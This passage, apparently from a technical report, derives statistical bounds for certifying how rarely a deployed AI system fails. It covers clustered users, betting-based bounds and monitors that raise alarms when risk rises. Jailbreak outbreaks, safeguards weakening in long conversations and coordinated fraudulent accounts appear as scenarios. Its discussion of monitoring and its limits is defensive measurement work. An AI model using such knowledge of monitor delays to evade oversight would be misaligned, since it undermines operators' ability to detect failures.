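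$$\mathrm{deff}=1+(\tilde m-1)\rho,\qquad \tilde m=\frac{\sum_j m_j^2}{\sum_j m_j}=\bar m\,(1+\mathrm{CV}^2).$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average number of interactions per user, and CV is the standard deviation of that number divided by $\bar m$. The size-weighted mean $\tilde m$ can be far above $\bar m$ because squaring the counts gives heavy users more weight.

For rare failures, $\rho$ is roughly the chance that another interaction from the same user fails, given that one did. Suppose every user in the example log had ten interactions. Pairing each of the 10 failures with the same user's 9 other interactions gives 90 pairs. The other interaction also failed in 6 to 12 of those pairs, depending on how the failures split among the 7 users, so $\rho$ is between 0.07 and 0.13.

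The number of failures per user is never negative, so the one-sided bound for heavy-tailed losses applies to it. Taking the users' interaction counts as given, it becomes

$$R\le r+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{deff}\,R\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

which is the bound for independent interactions with $n/\mathrm{deff}$ in place of $n$. The table applies it to three ways of dividing a million interactions among 100,000 users. The middle row has the shape of the WildChat data. Bounds are in failures per million interactions.

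| Interactions per user | Size-weighted mean | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | Bound, ρ = 0.1 | Bound from the heaviest user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for everyone | 10 | 526,000 | 28 | 79 |
| 1,240 for 170 users, about 8 for the rest | 268 | 36,000 | 185 | 7,450 |
| 50,000 for one user, 1,240 for 169, about 7 for the rest | 2,765 | 3,600 | 1,700 | 300,000 |

In the middle row, 0.17% of users contribute 98% of the sum of squares. In the bottom row, one account contributes 90% and makes the bound nine times as high.

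*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) treats the ordinary average group size as a reasonable approximation when groups are unequal, but *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* says it understates the sample needed and recommends a correction once CV exceeds 0.23. In the middle row, CV is 5.1, and using the ordinary average would give a bound of 28 instead of 185.

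The correlation also depends on the event. In a collection of documents that Noonan studied, the same 1,000 rows carried as much information as 217 independent observations for estimating the median, but 621 for the 95th percentile. So a company can't measure $\rho$ on common failures and reuse it for rare ones.

Noonan's formula also assumes that group size is unrelated to the outcome. This is doubtful for safety failures because OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. If failures are more frequent among heavy users, the size-weighted mean can be too small. The last column of the table avoids both assumptions by using the heaviest user's interaction count as the design effect.

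### From bounded losses to heavy-tailed totals

A user's total loss can be heavy-tailed simply because some users are very active. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference*, prove that if observations in a group are positively correlated, the group's total has finite variance only when the group's size has finite variance. If group sizes follow a power law with exponent below 2, clustered standard errors fail even when every individual loss is bounded.

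Such sizes occur in ordinary data. Sasaki and Wang grouped 4,808 men in an American survey by state. California alone had 629 of them, and the sizes of the largest groups followed a power law with an estimated exponent of 1.76. Their remedy is to give large groups less weight, which suits a regression coefficient that every group shares. But if an AI fails more or less often for heavy users than for others, giving those users less weight changes the failure rate being estimated.

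PAC-Bayes bounds built on dependency graphs face the same problem. Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, draw a point for each observation and connect the points that depend on one another. They then divide the points into sets with no connections inside them and apply the standard bound to each set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

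$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(\rho)\,\|\,R(\rho)\big)\le\frac{\chi^*}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac{n+\chi^*}{\delta\chi^*}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is again the posterior and $\chi^*$, the fractional chromatic number, is the smallest number of such sets, allowing fractions. If every pair of interactions from the same user is connected, each set can hold only one interaction per user, so $\chi^*$ equals the heaviest user's interaction count.

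For one fixed system, this bound is 184 per million if every user has ten interactions, 1.2% if the heaviest user has 1,240, and 26% if the heaviest user has 50,000. It keeps the logarithmic penalty for choosing among candidates, but one very active account can make it useless. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) extends the approach to dependence that fades with distance in the graph, so it doesn't help when a user's habits persist.

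### Regenerative processes

A bound can use the lengths of all the groups instead of only the longest. Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, prove one for regenerative processes, which start afresh at certain times, as a queue does whenever it empties. These times divide the process into independent cycles with the same distribution, and events within a cycle can depend on each other in any way. A company can give its log this structure by listing users in random order and treating each user's interactions as one cycle. Users must then be i.i.d. in both how much they use the system and what happens to them.

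Let $\Delta_j$ be the length of cycle $j$ and $L_j$ its total loss. The long-run rate is $R=\mathbb E[L_j]/\mathbb E[\Delta_j]$, the same ratio as before. The proof uses the discrepancy $\xi_j=R\Delta_j-L_j$, which has mean zero and absolute value at most $\Delta_j$.

1. **Set aside the long cycles.** The operator fixes a threshold $u$ in advance and replaces the discrepancy of any longer cycle with zero. This shifts the average discrepancy by at most
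$$\beta(u)=\mathbb E\big[\Delta_j\,\mathbf 1_{\{\Delta_j>u\}}\big].$$
2. **Build a supermartingale.** For a small constant $s$, multiply together the factors $(1+s\xi_j)/(1+s\beta(u))$, using the truncated discrepancies. Each factor is positive and has an expected value of at most 1.
3. **Stop at the end of the log.** The product's expected value is still at most 1 at the cycle that crosses the end, so Markov's inequality bounds it. Repeating the argument with the opposite sign covers errors in both directions.
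4. **Restore what was left out.** Removing the unfinished cycle costs at most $u$, and each long cycle counts at its full length.
5. **Choose $s$ from a fixed grid.** A union bound over the grid lets the observed cycle lengths determine the choice.

The result is an empirical Bernstein bound, meaning one that replaces an unknown variance with a quantity computed from the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

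$$|R-r|\le\frac{3\sqrt{H\ln(J/\delta)}+2u\,[\ln(J/\delta)+1]}{D}+\frac{T+M\beta(u)}{D}.$$

$D$ is the total length of the completed cycles, and $r$ is the observed rate within them. $H$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the completed cycles no longer than $u$, and $T$ is the total length of the completed cycles longer than $u$. $M$ is the number of cycles, including the unfinished one, and $J=2(1+\lceil\log_2\max\{1,n/u\}\rceil)$ accounts for the grid.

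The log supplies everything except $\beta(u)$. In a long log, $M\beta(u)/D$ approaches the share of all interactions that belong to cycles longer than $u$. With users as cycles, this is the share of long-run traffic from users with more than $u$ interactions, including users heavier than any in the log. A company that limits every user to $u$ interactions makes this term zero. Otherwise, the company has to assume how quickly the tail of the cycle-length distribution shrinks.

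The next table shows how fast the expected error shrinks with the thresholds that Banerjee and Alquier recommend. For the last column, we calculated $\beta(u)/\mathbb E[\Delta_j]$ for a log of a million interactions, assuming the chance that a cycle is longer than $t$ is exactly $e^{-0.1t}$ or $t^{-\alpha}$.

| Tail of the cycle length | Threshold $u$ | Expected error shrinks like | Unobservable term, per million |
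|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 139 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 13 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 100 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 68 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 1,000 | $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$ | 756 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 10,000 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8,300 |

For exponential tails and for any exponent above 2, the unobservable term shrinks faster than the rest of the bound. At exactly 2, the general guarantee makes it smaller than the rest by only a logarithmic factor. For exponents between 1 and 2, the error shrinks like $n^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$ and the unobservable term can be as large as the other terms, so leaving it out can seriously understate the error.

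Banerjee and Alquier acknowledge that without the term, the confidence interval is valid only as the log grows without limit. The term matters for rare failures even when it is technically minor. With an exponent of 3, it is nearly seven times the failure rate observed in the example log.

The PAC-Bayes version holds for every posterior at once. In a slightly loosened form, for any fixed $s$ between 0 and $1/(2u)$,

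$$R(\rho)\le r(\rho)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{sD}+\frac{sH+2u+T+M\beta(u)}{D}.$$

The unobservable term is the same for every candidate, so a company can find the posterior with the lowest bound without knowing the term's value. Karagulyan and Alquier's bound for Markov chains needs an estimate of the pseudo-spectral gap to do this. With exponential tails, the posterior chosen this way has an expected true rate within about $\sqrt{d\,(\log n)/n}$ of the best candidate's, where $d$ reflects how many parameters the candidates have. This makes the method more useful for choosing a system than for certifying one.

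#### The leading term on the example log

The simplest test treats each interaction in the example log as its own cycle. Every length is then 1, so a threshold of $u=1$ makes the unobservable term zero. $H$ and $D$ are both a million, $J$ is 42 and $\ln(42/0.05)$ is 6.73. The leading term is

$$\frac{3\sqrt{10^6\times6.73}}{10^6}\approx0.0078,$$

or about 8 in 1,000, which is 780 times the observed failure rate. With users as cycles it rises to 2.4% if everyone has ten interactions, and to 12% for the WildChat shape even if 1,240 is a strict limit.

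The bound is this loose because $H$ contains squared lengths rather than squared discrepancies. A user who met no failures adds as much to $H$ as a user with an equally long record of only failures. With cycles of length 1, the squared discrepancies add up to about 10, while $H$ is a million. If the theorem held with 10 in place of $H$, the leading term would be 25 per million.

Banerjee and Alquier also show that the error is approximately normal in long logs, and for this result they do estimate the variance from the squared discrepancies. When each user is treated as a cycle, this again gives the clustered standard error, with the same weaknesses.

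They also prove that if the cycle lengths have a suitably bounded moment of order above 2, no method can improve on an error of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the average cycle length. That limit is for methods that must handle every loss between 0 and 1, including common failures, so bounds that use the rarity of failures can do better. One example is the one-sided bound of 79 per million for the case where everyone has ten interactions.

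### When users depend on one another

All these bounds need independent users. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) calls this assumption usually reasonable for online experiments. But an experiment compares two groups over the same days, so events that affect both equally largely cancel out, whereas a certificate has no comparison group to cancel them.

Even very weak correlation between users can greatly reduce the information in a log. If the outcomes of every pair of users have a correlation of 0.0001, the design effect for 100,000 users is $1+99{,}999\times0.0001$, or about 11. The log then carries as much information as about 9,100 independent users, and adding more users can't raise this above 10,000.

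Shared prompts link users, as with the jailbreak that 211 WildChat users sent. News events do too, since a disaster or an election can lead thousands of people to ask the same sensitive question within hours. Zhao adds that requests can share an outage, a stored response or a set of retrieved documents. A model update also links users, so the company has to analyse the periods before and after it separately.

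Suppose 5 in 100,000 users encounter a failure in an ordinary period, but in one period out of ten a new jailbreak spreads and the number rises to 105. The long-run average is 15 per 100,000. The user-level bound falls below 15 in about 93% of ordinary periods, so the nominally 95% certificate is wrong about the long-run average in 84% of all periods.

Separate accounts are not independent when an attacker coordinates them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described campaigns in which three AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract Claude's capabilities. A user-level analysis would count those accounts as about 24,000 independent users, even though only three organisations were behind them.

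Merging linked accounts restores independence if the company can find them all, but it changes what the bound covers. If one person controlled all 7 affected accounts in the example log, the number of affected units would fall from 7 to 1 and the bound would fall from 13.1 to 4.7 per 100,000, even though the failures would be the same. A unit could be one person or a campaign with thousands of accounts, so the number of failures per unit would have an even heavier tail.

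## Certifying the average risk of the logged period

An operator who certifies the period-average rate does not need to assume independent users, fading correlation or a Markov chain. This rate is the average, over all logged interactions, of each one's probability of failure given everything before it. On the example log, the bound is 19.9 failures per million, and it holds however the interactions depend on one another. The Clopper–Pearson bound is lower, at 17.0 per million, but it assumes independent interactions.

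### A bet against the failures

Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on tosses of a fair coin, choosing each stake after seeing the earlier tosses. Under any strategy, the expected fortune after the next toss equals the current fortune. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. If the casino keeps part of each win, the fortune is a supermartingale, since its expected value never rises.

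Ville's inequality means that a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets at fair or worse odds, and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. This is because, if the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars, the expected final fortune is still at most one dollar, and it is at least 20 dollars times the chance of getting there.

Now imagine a gambler who bets that the AI system will fail less often than its true probabilities imply. Let $p_i$ be the probability that interaction $i$ fails, given everything before it, and fix a number $\lambda>0$ in advance. After each interaction, the gambler's fortune is multiplied by

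$$\exp\big((1-e^{-\lambda})\,p_i-\lambda\ell_i\big).$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, a failure roughly halves the fortune, and a good interaction raises it by a fraction of about $p_i/2$. The bet is never favourable, because

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{-\lambda\ell_i}\mid\text{past}\big]=1-(1-e^{-\lambda})\,p_i\le\exp\big(-(1-e^{-\lambda})\,p_i\big).$$

The fortune is therefore a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, it stays below $1/\delta$ forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. Taking logarithms after $n$ interactions and $k$ failures gives

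$$\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\le\frac{\lambda k+\ln(1/\delta)}{1-e^{-\lambda}} .$$

For the example log, this is (7 + 3.0) / 0.503, or 19.9 expected failures in a million interactions. The inequality holds for the true $p_i$, even though nobody knows them and so could not place these bets. The $p_i$ can depend on the past in any way. For example, if a user finds a jailbreak and repeats it, $p_i$ rises for the repeats, and the sum includes the increase.

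The Clopper–Pearson bound, by contrast, can fail when failure probabilities depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose the failure probability is 6 per million during the first half of a million-interaction log. If no failure occurs in that half, people lose interest and the probability falls to zero for the second half; otherwise it is 3.5 per million. The sum of the $p_i$ is then 3.0 or 4.75. The 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 2.996 for a log with no failures and 4.744 for a log with one, so it is too low in both cases. These logs occur 5.0% and 2.6% of the time, so the bound is wrong 7.6% of the time instead of at most 5%.

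The best $\lambda$ depends on the number of failures, which the company doesn't know in advance. It can instead split the imaginary dollar equally among three gamblers who use $\lambda$ = 0.2, 0.7 and 3. Their combined fortune is still a supermartingale, and it reaches at least 20 dollars whenever one of them multiplies their stake by 60. So $\ln 60$ replaces $\ln 20$, and the company can use whichever $\lambda$ gives the lowest bound. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures.

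| Failures in a million | λ = 0.7 | Three values of λ | Best λ picked afterwards (not valid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 145 | 133 | 127 |

### Several candidates and unbounded costs

With several candidates, the prior divides the dollar among them, and each has its own gambler. The total fortune is again a supermartingale, so the usual change of measure gives a bound for every posterior $\rho$ and every log length at once:

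$$\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(\rho)\le\frac{\lambda k(\rho)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{1-e^{-\lambda}} .$$

Here $p_i(\rho)$ and $k(\rho)$ are posterior averages. Choosing one of 100 equally weighted candidates raises the example log's bound from 19.9 to 29.0 per million. In *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, Chugg, Wang and Ramdas prove more generally that any suitable family of supermartingales produces a PAC-Bayes bound in the same way.

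For costs with no upper limit, they use the conditional second moment $\mathbb E[\ell_i^2\mid\text{past}]$. The resulting bound has the same form as the one-sided KL bound for independent losses:

$$R(\rho)\le r(\rho)+\frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_\rho\,\mathbb E\big[\ell_i^2\mid\text{past}\big]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n\lambda},$$

where $R(\rho)$ is now the period-average cost. The value of $\lambda$ has to stay constant if the risk changes over time, since otherwise the bound would cover a weighted average that favours some interactions.

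The middle term is difficult because the company can't read it from the log, so it has to assume a limit that covers the most dangerous stretches of the period. If every interaction had a one-in-a-million chance of costing a million dollars, the margin above the observed average would be 2.45 dollars, as before. If the model could also make payments for a tenth of the log, and the chance was ten times as high during that part, the average second moment would nearly double and the margin would rise to 3.37 dollars.

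A lemma in *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) covers non-negative losses whose conditional moments are finite only up to some order between 1 and 2, so infinite variance doesn't rule out this approach either.

### Which bounds stay valid while the company watches

*PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011) extended PAC-Bayes to dependent data of this kind. Its kl bound closely resembles the one for independent data, but it requires every interaction to have the same conditional mean loss regardless of what happened before. For yes-or-no failures, this condition is equivalent to independence, so the theorem adds nothing to the independent-data bound for a failure count. The paper's other bounds let the conditional mean change but require bounded losses.

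All the bounds from Seldin and colleagues hold for one log length fixed in advance. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) lists a later bound for martingales with unbounded steps. The supermartingale bound of Haddouche and Guedj holds at every log length, and Chugg and colleagues extended most of the older bounds to hold at every length too.

The next table applies them to the example log for one fixed system. Its figures are in failures per million interactions, and each uses a $\lambda$ suited to about ten failures.

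| Bound | Assumption about the losses | Valid at every log length | Example log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldin and colleagues, kl | Constant conditional mean | No | 40.9 |
| Seldin and colleagues, Hoeffding–Azuma | Bounded | Once extended | 1,368 |
| Seldin and colleagues, Bernstein | Bounded | Once extended | 26.9 |
| Haddouche and Guedj | Finite conditional second moment | Yes | 26.5 |
| Chugg and colleagues, second moment | Finite conditional second moment | Yes | 21.3 |
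| The betting bound above | Yes-or-no failures | Yes | 19.9 |

The extensions of the Hoeffding–Azuma and Bernstein bounds are as tight as the originals. The kl bound is harder to extend because its proof doesn't produce an ordinary supermartingale. Chugg and colleagues give a version for independent data that is valid at every log length, but on the example log it gives about 60 per million, compared with 32.3 per million for the fixed-length bound.

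A company that monitors risk on a dashboard checks its bound repeatedly as the log grows, so the bound must be valid at every log length. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated independent yes-or-no data and recomputed an ordinary 90% bound as observations arrived. At any single sample size, the bound was wrong in about 10% of runs. The share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10% and kept rising, while a bound based on betting stayed within its error limit.

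With the betting bound, the company can look back and publish the certificate from whichever day it was lowest. Markov's inequality alone would not justify this. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information on trajectories*, simulated a fair betting process and recorded its highest value so far. After 197 steps, the expected value of that maximum had passed 20 times the starting fortune, so Markov's inequality gave no guarantee at 95% confidence. Ville's inequality still limits the chance of reaching 20 times the starting fortune to 5%.

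The company can choose when the period ends, but the guarantee fails if it looks back over the log and starts the count after a bad week. Allowing for ten possible starting weeks adds $\ln 10$ to the confidence term and raises the bound for ten observed failures to 24.4 expected failures. This bound corresponds to a higher failure rate when the chosen period is shorter.

### What the bound leaves out

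The dependence hasn't disappeared. It has moved into the definition of the rate, which follows the history that actually happened.

In the ten-week example, the bound of 19.9 per million covers the period-average rate of 10 but not next month's rate of 21.6.

A log may also contain no attacks. Ten calm weeks in a row occur with probability $0.5\times0.8^9$, or 6.7%. Such a log would typically contain five failures, giving a bound of 12.9 per million, which is above the period-average rate of 5 but below the long-run rate of 17.5.

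Rarer events can make the difference much larger. Suppose each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of starting an outbreak, in which a new jailbreak makes the next thousand interactions fail. About 37% of million-interaction logs contain no outbreak. The period-average rate in those logs is about 1 per million, because it includes the chance of an outbreak's first failure but not the thousand failures that would follow. The certificate is 6.0 per million, while the long-run rate is about 1,000 per million.

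#### What counts as the past

The meaning of $p_i$ also depends on when "everything before" ends. If it ends just before a request arrives, $p_i$ includes the chance that the next user will ask for something dangerous. If it includes the request, $p_i$ is the request's elicitation probability, and the only remaining uncertainty is how the model samples its response. The formula is valid for either definition.

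The second definition suits a question about the model, such as how often it would fail if it answered each logged request again in the same context. But if the model always gives the same response to the same input, each $p_i$ is 0 or 1, the sum is the ten failures already counted, and the certificate adds no information. Even then, the first definition still accounts for chance in which requests arrived.

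#### Candidates that never ran

The PAC-Bayes version needs a loss for every candidate on every interaction. This is straightforward for a monitor that only labels conversations, because the conversations would have been the same without it. It is harder for a different system prompt or adapter, which would have changed the conversations. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes deployment as a process in which each prompt can depend on the model's earlier responses and on feedback from users and tools.

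Suppose the deployed model refuses a dangerous request and the user gives up. If the company replays the request to a candidate model that complies, the company records one failure. If the candidate had been deployed, the user might have asked nine follow-up questions and received nine more harmful answers. A certificate computed from replayed responses covers the candidate's average chance of failing when it replaces one response at a time in conversations shaped by another model. It doesn't cover the failure rate the candidate would have in its own deployment.

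The company can test candidates properly by assigning each new conversation to one of them at random and keeping it with that candidate. Seldin and colleagues intended their inequalities for a related use, in which an operator weights each outcome by one over the probability of choosing the option that produced it. The weighting works even if the operator adjusts the probabilities as results come in. But with 100 equally likely candidates, each handles only about 10,000 of a million interactions, and each failure has a weight of 100.

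### From the logged period to next month

To turn the certificate into a forecast, the company has to assume a limit on how much the risk can rise. If next month's rate is at most $c$ times the period-average rate, then $19.9c$ per million is a valid bound for next month. In the ten-week example, $c$ would have to be at least 2.16, which gives a bound of 43 per million. If the company allowed for a rise as large as the one in hateful content between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the bound would be 66 per million.

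A company that can tell calm weeks from attack weeks can do better by certifying the two kinds separately, using half of the error probability for each. Suppose there were four failures in the 800,000 calm interactions and six in the 200,000 attack interactions. With $\lambda=0.7$, the bounds are 16.1 per million for calm weeks and 78.4 per million for attack weeks. If the failure rate within each kind of week stays the same, next month's rate is at most 78.4 per million whatever the mix of weeks. Using the known 80% chance that each week is the same kind as the one before lowers the bound to 57.4 per million.

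The company still has to assume that a new attack will be no worse than the last and that no third kind of week will occur, and it cannot verify either assumption from the log.

### Detecting a rise in risk

A company can also keep checking whether its assumption still holds. Podkopaev and Ramdas first compute an upper bound on the model's risk under normal conditions from labelled data. During deployment, they maintain a lower bound on the running risk, which is the average expected loss since monitoring began. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. If the running risk never exceeds the normal risk by more than that tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$.

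The method does not raise an alarm over harmless changes in traffic. In one test, an image classifier trained on clean handwritten digits had to classify distorted ones. Of the distortions tested, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently triggered an alarm, although people read shifted digits easily.

Their method requires bounded losses, correct labels for at least some of the new data, and independent observations, although the distribution can drift. For failure counts, reversing the earlier bet removes the need for independence. To test whether the running rate has exceeded $c$, the company raises an alarm when

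$$\lambda k-(e^\lambda-1)\,c\,n\ge\ln(1/\delta).$$

Suppose the limit is 20 failures per million, the company sets $\lambda=\ln 3$, and the true rate is 60 per million from the start. The left side grows by about 25.9 per million interactions, so an alarm typically comes after about 116,000 interactions and seven failures.

The delay is much longer if the model first handles a million interactions at 10 failures per million, because those interactions keep the running average low after the rate rises. When the rate jumps to 60, the running average takes another 250,000 interactions to pass the limit of 20, and the alarm takes about 1.24 million to go off.

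Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy: start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any test does. A test that begins when the rate jumps needs only the original 116,000 interactions. However, the guarantee is weaker, since with weekly tests at $\delta=0.05$ it ensures only that false alarms come at least 20 weeks apart on average. Extending that average gap to five years lengthens the typical delay to about 215,000 interactions, or roughly two weeks of traffic.

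Small increases take much longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay is inversely related to the size of the rise in expected loss. In the ten-week example, attack weeks have a rate of 30 per million. Even with $\lambda$ tuned for that rate, a test against a limit of 20 per million needs about 1.4 million interactions, or 14 weeks. Attacks last five weeks on average, so most would end before the alarm.

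Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to shorten the delay in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They use prediction-powered inference, which combines a few correct labels with many from another model. They tested the method on a small language model that answered benchmark questions, with one correct label and 15 machine labels at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the running risk passed its limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 on average, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the correct labels. When GPT-4.1 supplied the machine labels, the average fell to about 450.

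Those experiments mostly allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm and concerned frequent errors, for which a judge's labels are most useful. Zhang and colleagues also target persistent deterioration. They contrast this with methods like that of Timans and colleagues (2025), which test the risk at each moment, so a good early record doesn't offset a later problem.

Betting can also flag individual conversations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method by Sadhuka and colleagues that scores each step of a model's work, then divides the likelihood of those scores in a failed attempt by their likelihood in a successful one. If this ratio is known exactly, stopping when it reaches 20 interrupts at most 5% of successful attempts. This can prevent some failures, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur.

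### After a model update

The betting bound remains valid if the model is updated during the logged period. Each $p_i$ is conditional on the past, including which model was in service, so the sum includes each version's own failure probabilities. No KL term is needed if the company chose each version using only earlier data. Haddouche and Guedj also cover a posterior that the operator revises repeatedly, with a separate KL divergence for each revision.

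The result is an average over versions, so to certify the current version, the company has to start a new count when the update goes live. Suppose the old version failed nine times in 800,000 interactions and the new one has failed once in 200,000. The new version's observed rate is 5 per million, but its bound is 36.7 per million. The company can update in response to a failure without invalidating either count, provided it decides when to update using only what it has seen so far.

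Xie similarly argues that old guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt when a monitor detects a change of regime. Updates to the model can alter the failure rate, as can changes to the retrieval system, the available tools or the rules for refusing requests. A company that doesn't record these changes won't know when to restart the count.

Frequent updates leave little evidence about each version. If the company updates every week, a version that fails once in its 100,000 interactions has a failure rate bound of 73 per million. For all ten weekly certificates to hold simultaneously at 95% confidence, that bound rises to 119 per million. The bound on the average failure rate over the ten weeks is still 19.9 per million, so the company can certify this average more tightly than the failure rate of any single version.

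## How tight the bounds are and how much data they need

The table lists the main bounds for the example log, in which 10 of a million interactions failed. Each bound holds with 95% confidence for one system that the company chose in advance. If interactions are i.i.d., the period-average rate, the long-run rate and next month's rate are equal, so a bound that assumes i.i.d. interactions covers all three.

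| Bound | Rate covered | Main assumptions | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | All three | I.i.d. interactions | 17.0 |
| Betting bound | Period average | None about dependence | 19.9 |
| One-sided KL | All three | I.i.d. interactions | 21.3 |
| Chi-square | All three | I.i.d. interactions, known variance of 0.00001 | 24.1 |
| PAC-Bayes-kl | All three | I.i.d. interactions | 32.3 |
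| Betting bound times 2.16 | Next month | Risk at most 2.16 times the period average | 43 |
| One-sided bound by user | Long run | Independent users with ten interactions each | 79 |
| φ-mixing | Long run | Stationary traffic, dependence halves every 10 interactions | 318 |
| Markov chain, variance kept | Long run | Stationary chain with the same dependence | 569 |
| Hoeffding | All three | I.i.d. interactions | 1,234 |
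| α-mixing, Alquier and Guedj | Long run | Stationary traffic with the same dependence | 12,023 |
| Markov chain, Karagulyan and Alquier | Long run | Stationary chain with the same dependence | 13,850 |
| Regenerative cycles, Banerjee and Alquier | Long run | Independent users with ten interactions each | At least 24,000 |

The bounds below 600 all use the fact that a rare yes-or-no failure has a variance roughly equal to the failure rate. One interaction's loss has a standard deviation of √0.00001, or 0.0032. Hoeffding's bound and the three below it use only the fact that losses lie between 0 and 1, so they have to allow for a standard deviation of 0.5 or more, which is at least 158 times as large. The error term grows in proportion to the standard deviation. With independent interactions, the chi-square bound adds 14 per million to the observed rate if it uses the true variance and 2,236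 per million if it uses the largest possible variance.

Dependence of this strength has a smaller effect, raising the φ-mixing bound from 37 to 318 per million, a factor of about nine. Ignoring the variance also loosens a bound less when failures are more common. For a system that fails 1% of the time, the largest possible standard deviation is only five times the true one, so the same bounds can look reasonably tight in experiments with large error rates.

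When the company chooses the system from 100 candidates, the chi-square bound is 151 per million and drops to last among the first five bounds. The other four keep their order.

### How many interactions a target requires

Suppose the company wants to certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000, and the system never fails while the company collects the log. The binomial formula requires $\ln 20\times100{,}000$ interactions, or about 300,000. The chi-square bound requires

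$$n=\frac{s^2}{\delta B^2},$$

where $B$ is the target rate and $s^2$ is the variance of one loss. With the true variance for a rate of 1 in 100,000, this is 2 million. The α-mixing bound of Alquier and Guedj uses 1/4 instead of the true variance even when there is no dependence, so it requires 50 billion. If dependence halves every 10 interactions, it requires 1.4 trillion.

The next table compares these numbers with traffic and labeling costs. The example company handles 100,000 interactions a week. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure that Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

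| Method | Failure-free interactions | Example company | ChatGPT | Labels at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 300,000 | 3 weeks | 10 seconds | 5,000 hours |
| Chi-square, true variance | 2 million | 20 weeks | 69 seconds | 33,000 hours |
| φ-mixing, dependence halves every 10 | 30 million | 6 years | 17 minutes | 500,000 hours |
| Hoeffding | 15 billion | 2,900 years | 6 days | 250 million hours |
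| α-mixing, no dependence | 50 billion | 9,600 years | 20 days | 830 million hours |

A service as large as ChatGPT has plenty of traffic, so labels are the main constraint. Ten seconds of messages would also be a poor sample, since they'd share the same time of day, news and attacks.

A target ten times stricter multiplies the binomial data requirement by ten and the Hoeffding and α-mixing requirements by a hundred. The binomial requirement also rises to 3 million if each user's ten interactions always succeed or fail together.

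Each failure in the log raises the number of interactions required. Under the binomial formula, the company needs 474,000 interactions with one failure, 1.05 million with five, and 1.7 million with ten. A system therefore has to be much better than the target to pass quickly. If its true failure rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 interactions without a failure. To give such a system an 82% chance of passing, the company should plan a log of 1.94 million interactions and allow up to 12 failures.

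### PAC-Bayes or a held-out test

If the company used the same log to choose its system, it needs more data. In the version of the kl bound for a single chosen system, each unit of KL divergence adds 100,000 to the number of failure-free interactions needed for this target. Choosing one of 100 equally weighted prompts gives a divergence of 4.6, which raises the total from 300,000 to 760,000. The 80-bit adapter from the earlier example has a divergence of 63.1, which raises the total to 6.6 million.

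A held-out test needs 300,000 interactions however complicated the system is. With 760,000 interactions, the company could use 460,000 to choose its prompt and the other 300,000 to certify it, and get the same guarantee. PAC-Bayes is better only if using the extra 300,000 to choose would have led to a noticeably better prompt. For the adapter, holding out 300,000 of the 6.6 million interactions leaves 95% of them for training.

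*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) reports that the exact binomial test bound gave better guarantees than PAC-Bayes bounds on datasets of about 30 to 60 examples. Small datasets should suit PAC-Bayes best, because data is scarce and setting aside a test set leaves less for training. The experiments used simple one-dimensional classification problems, with the prior, the learning algorithm and the form of the bound tuned by computer to get the tightest guarantee. The tuned bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound, a common test bound that is the kl inequality with $\ln(1/\delta)$ as its confidence term.

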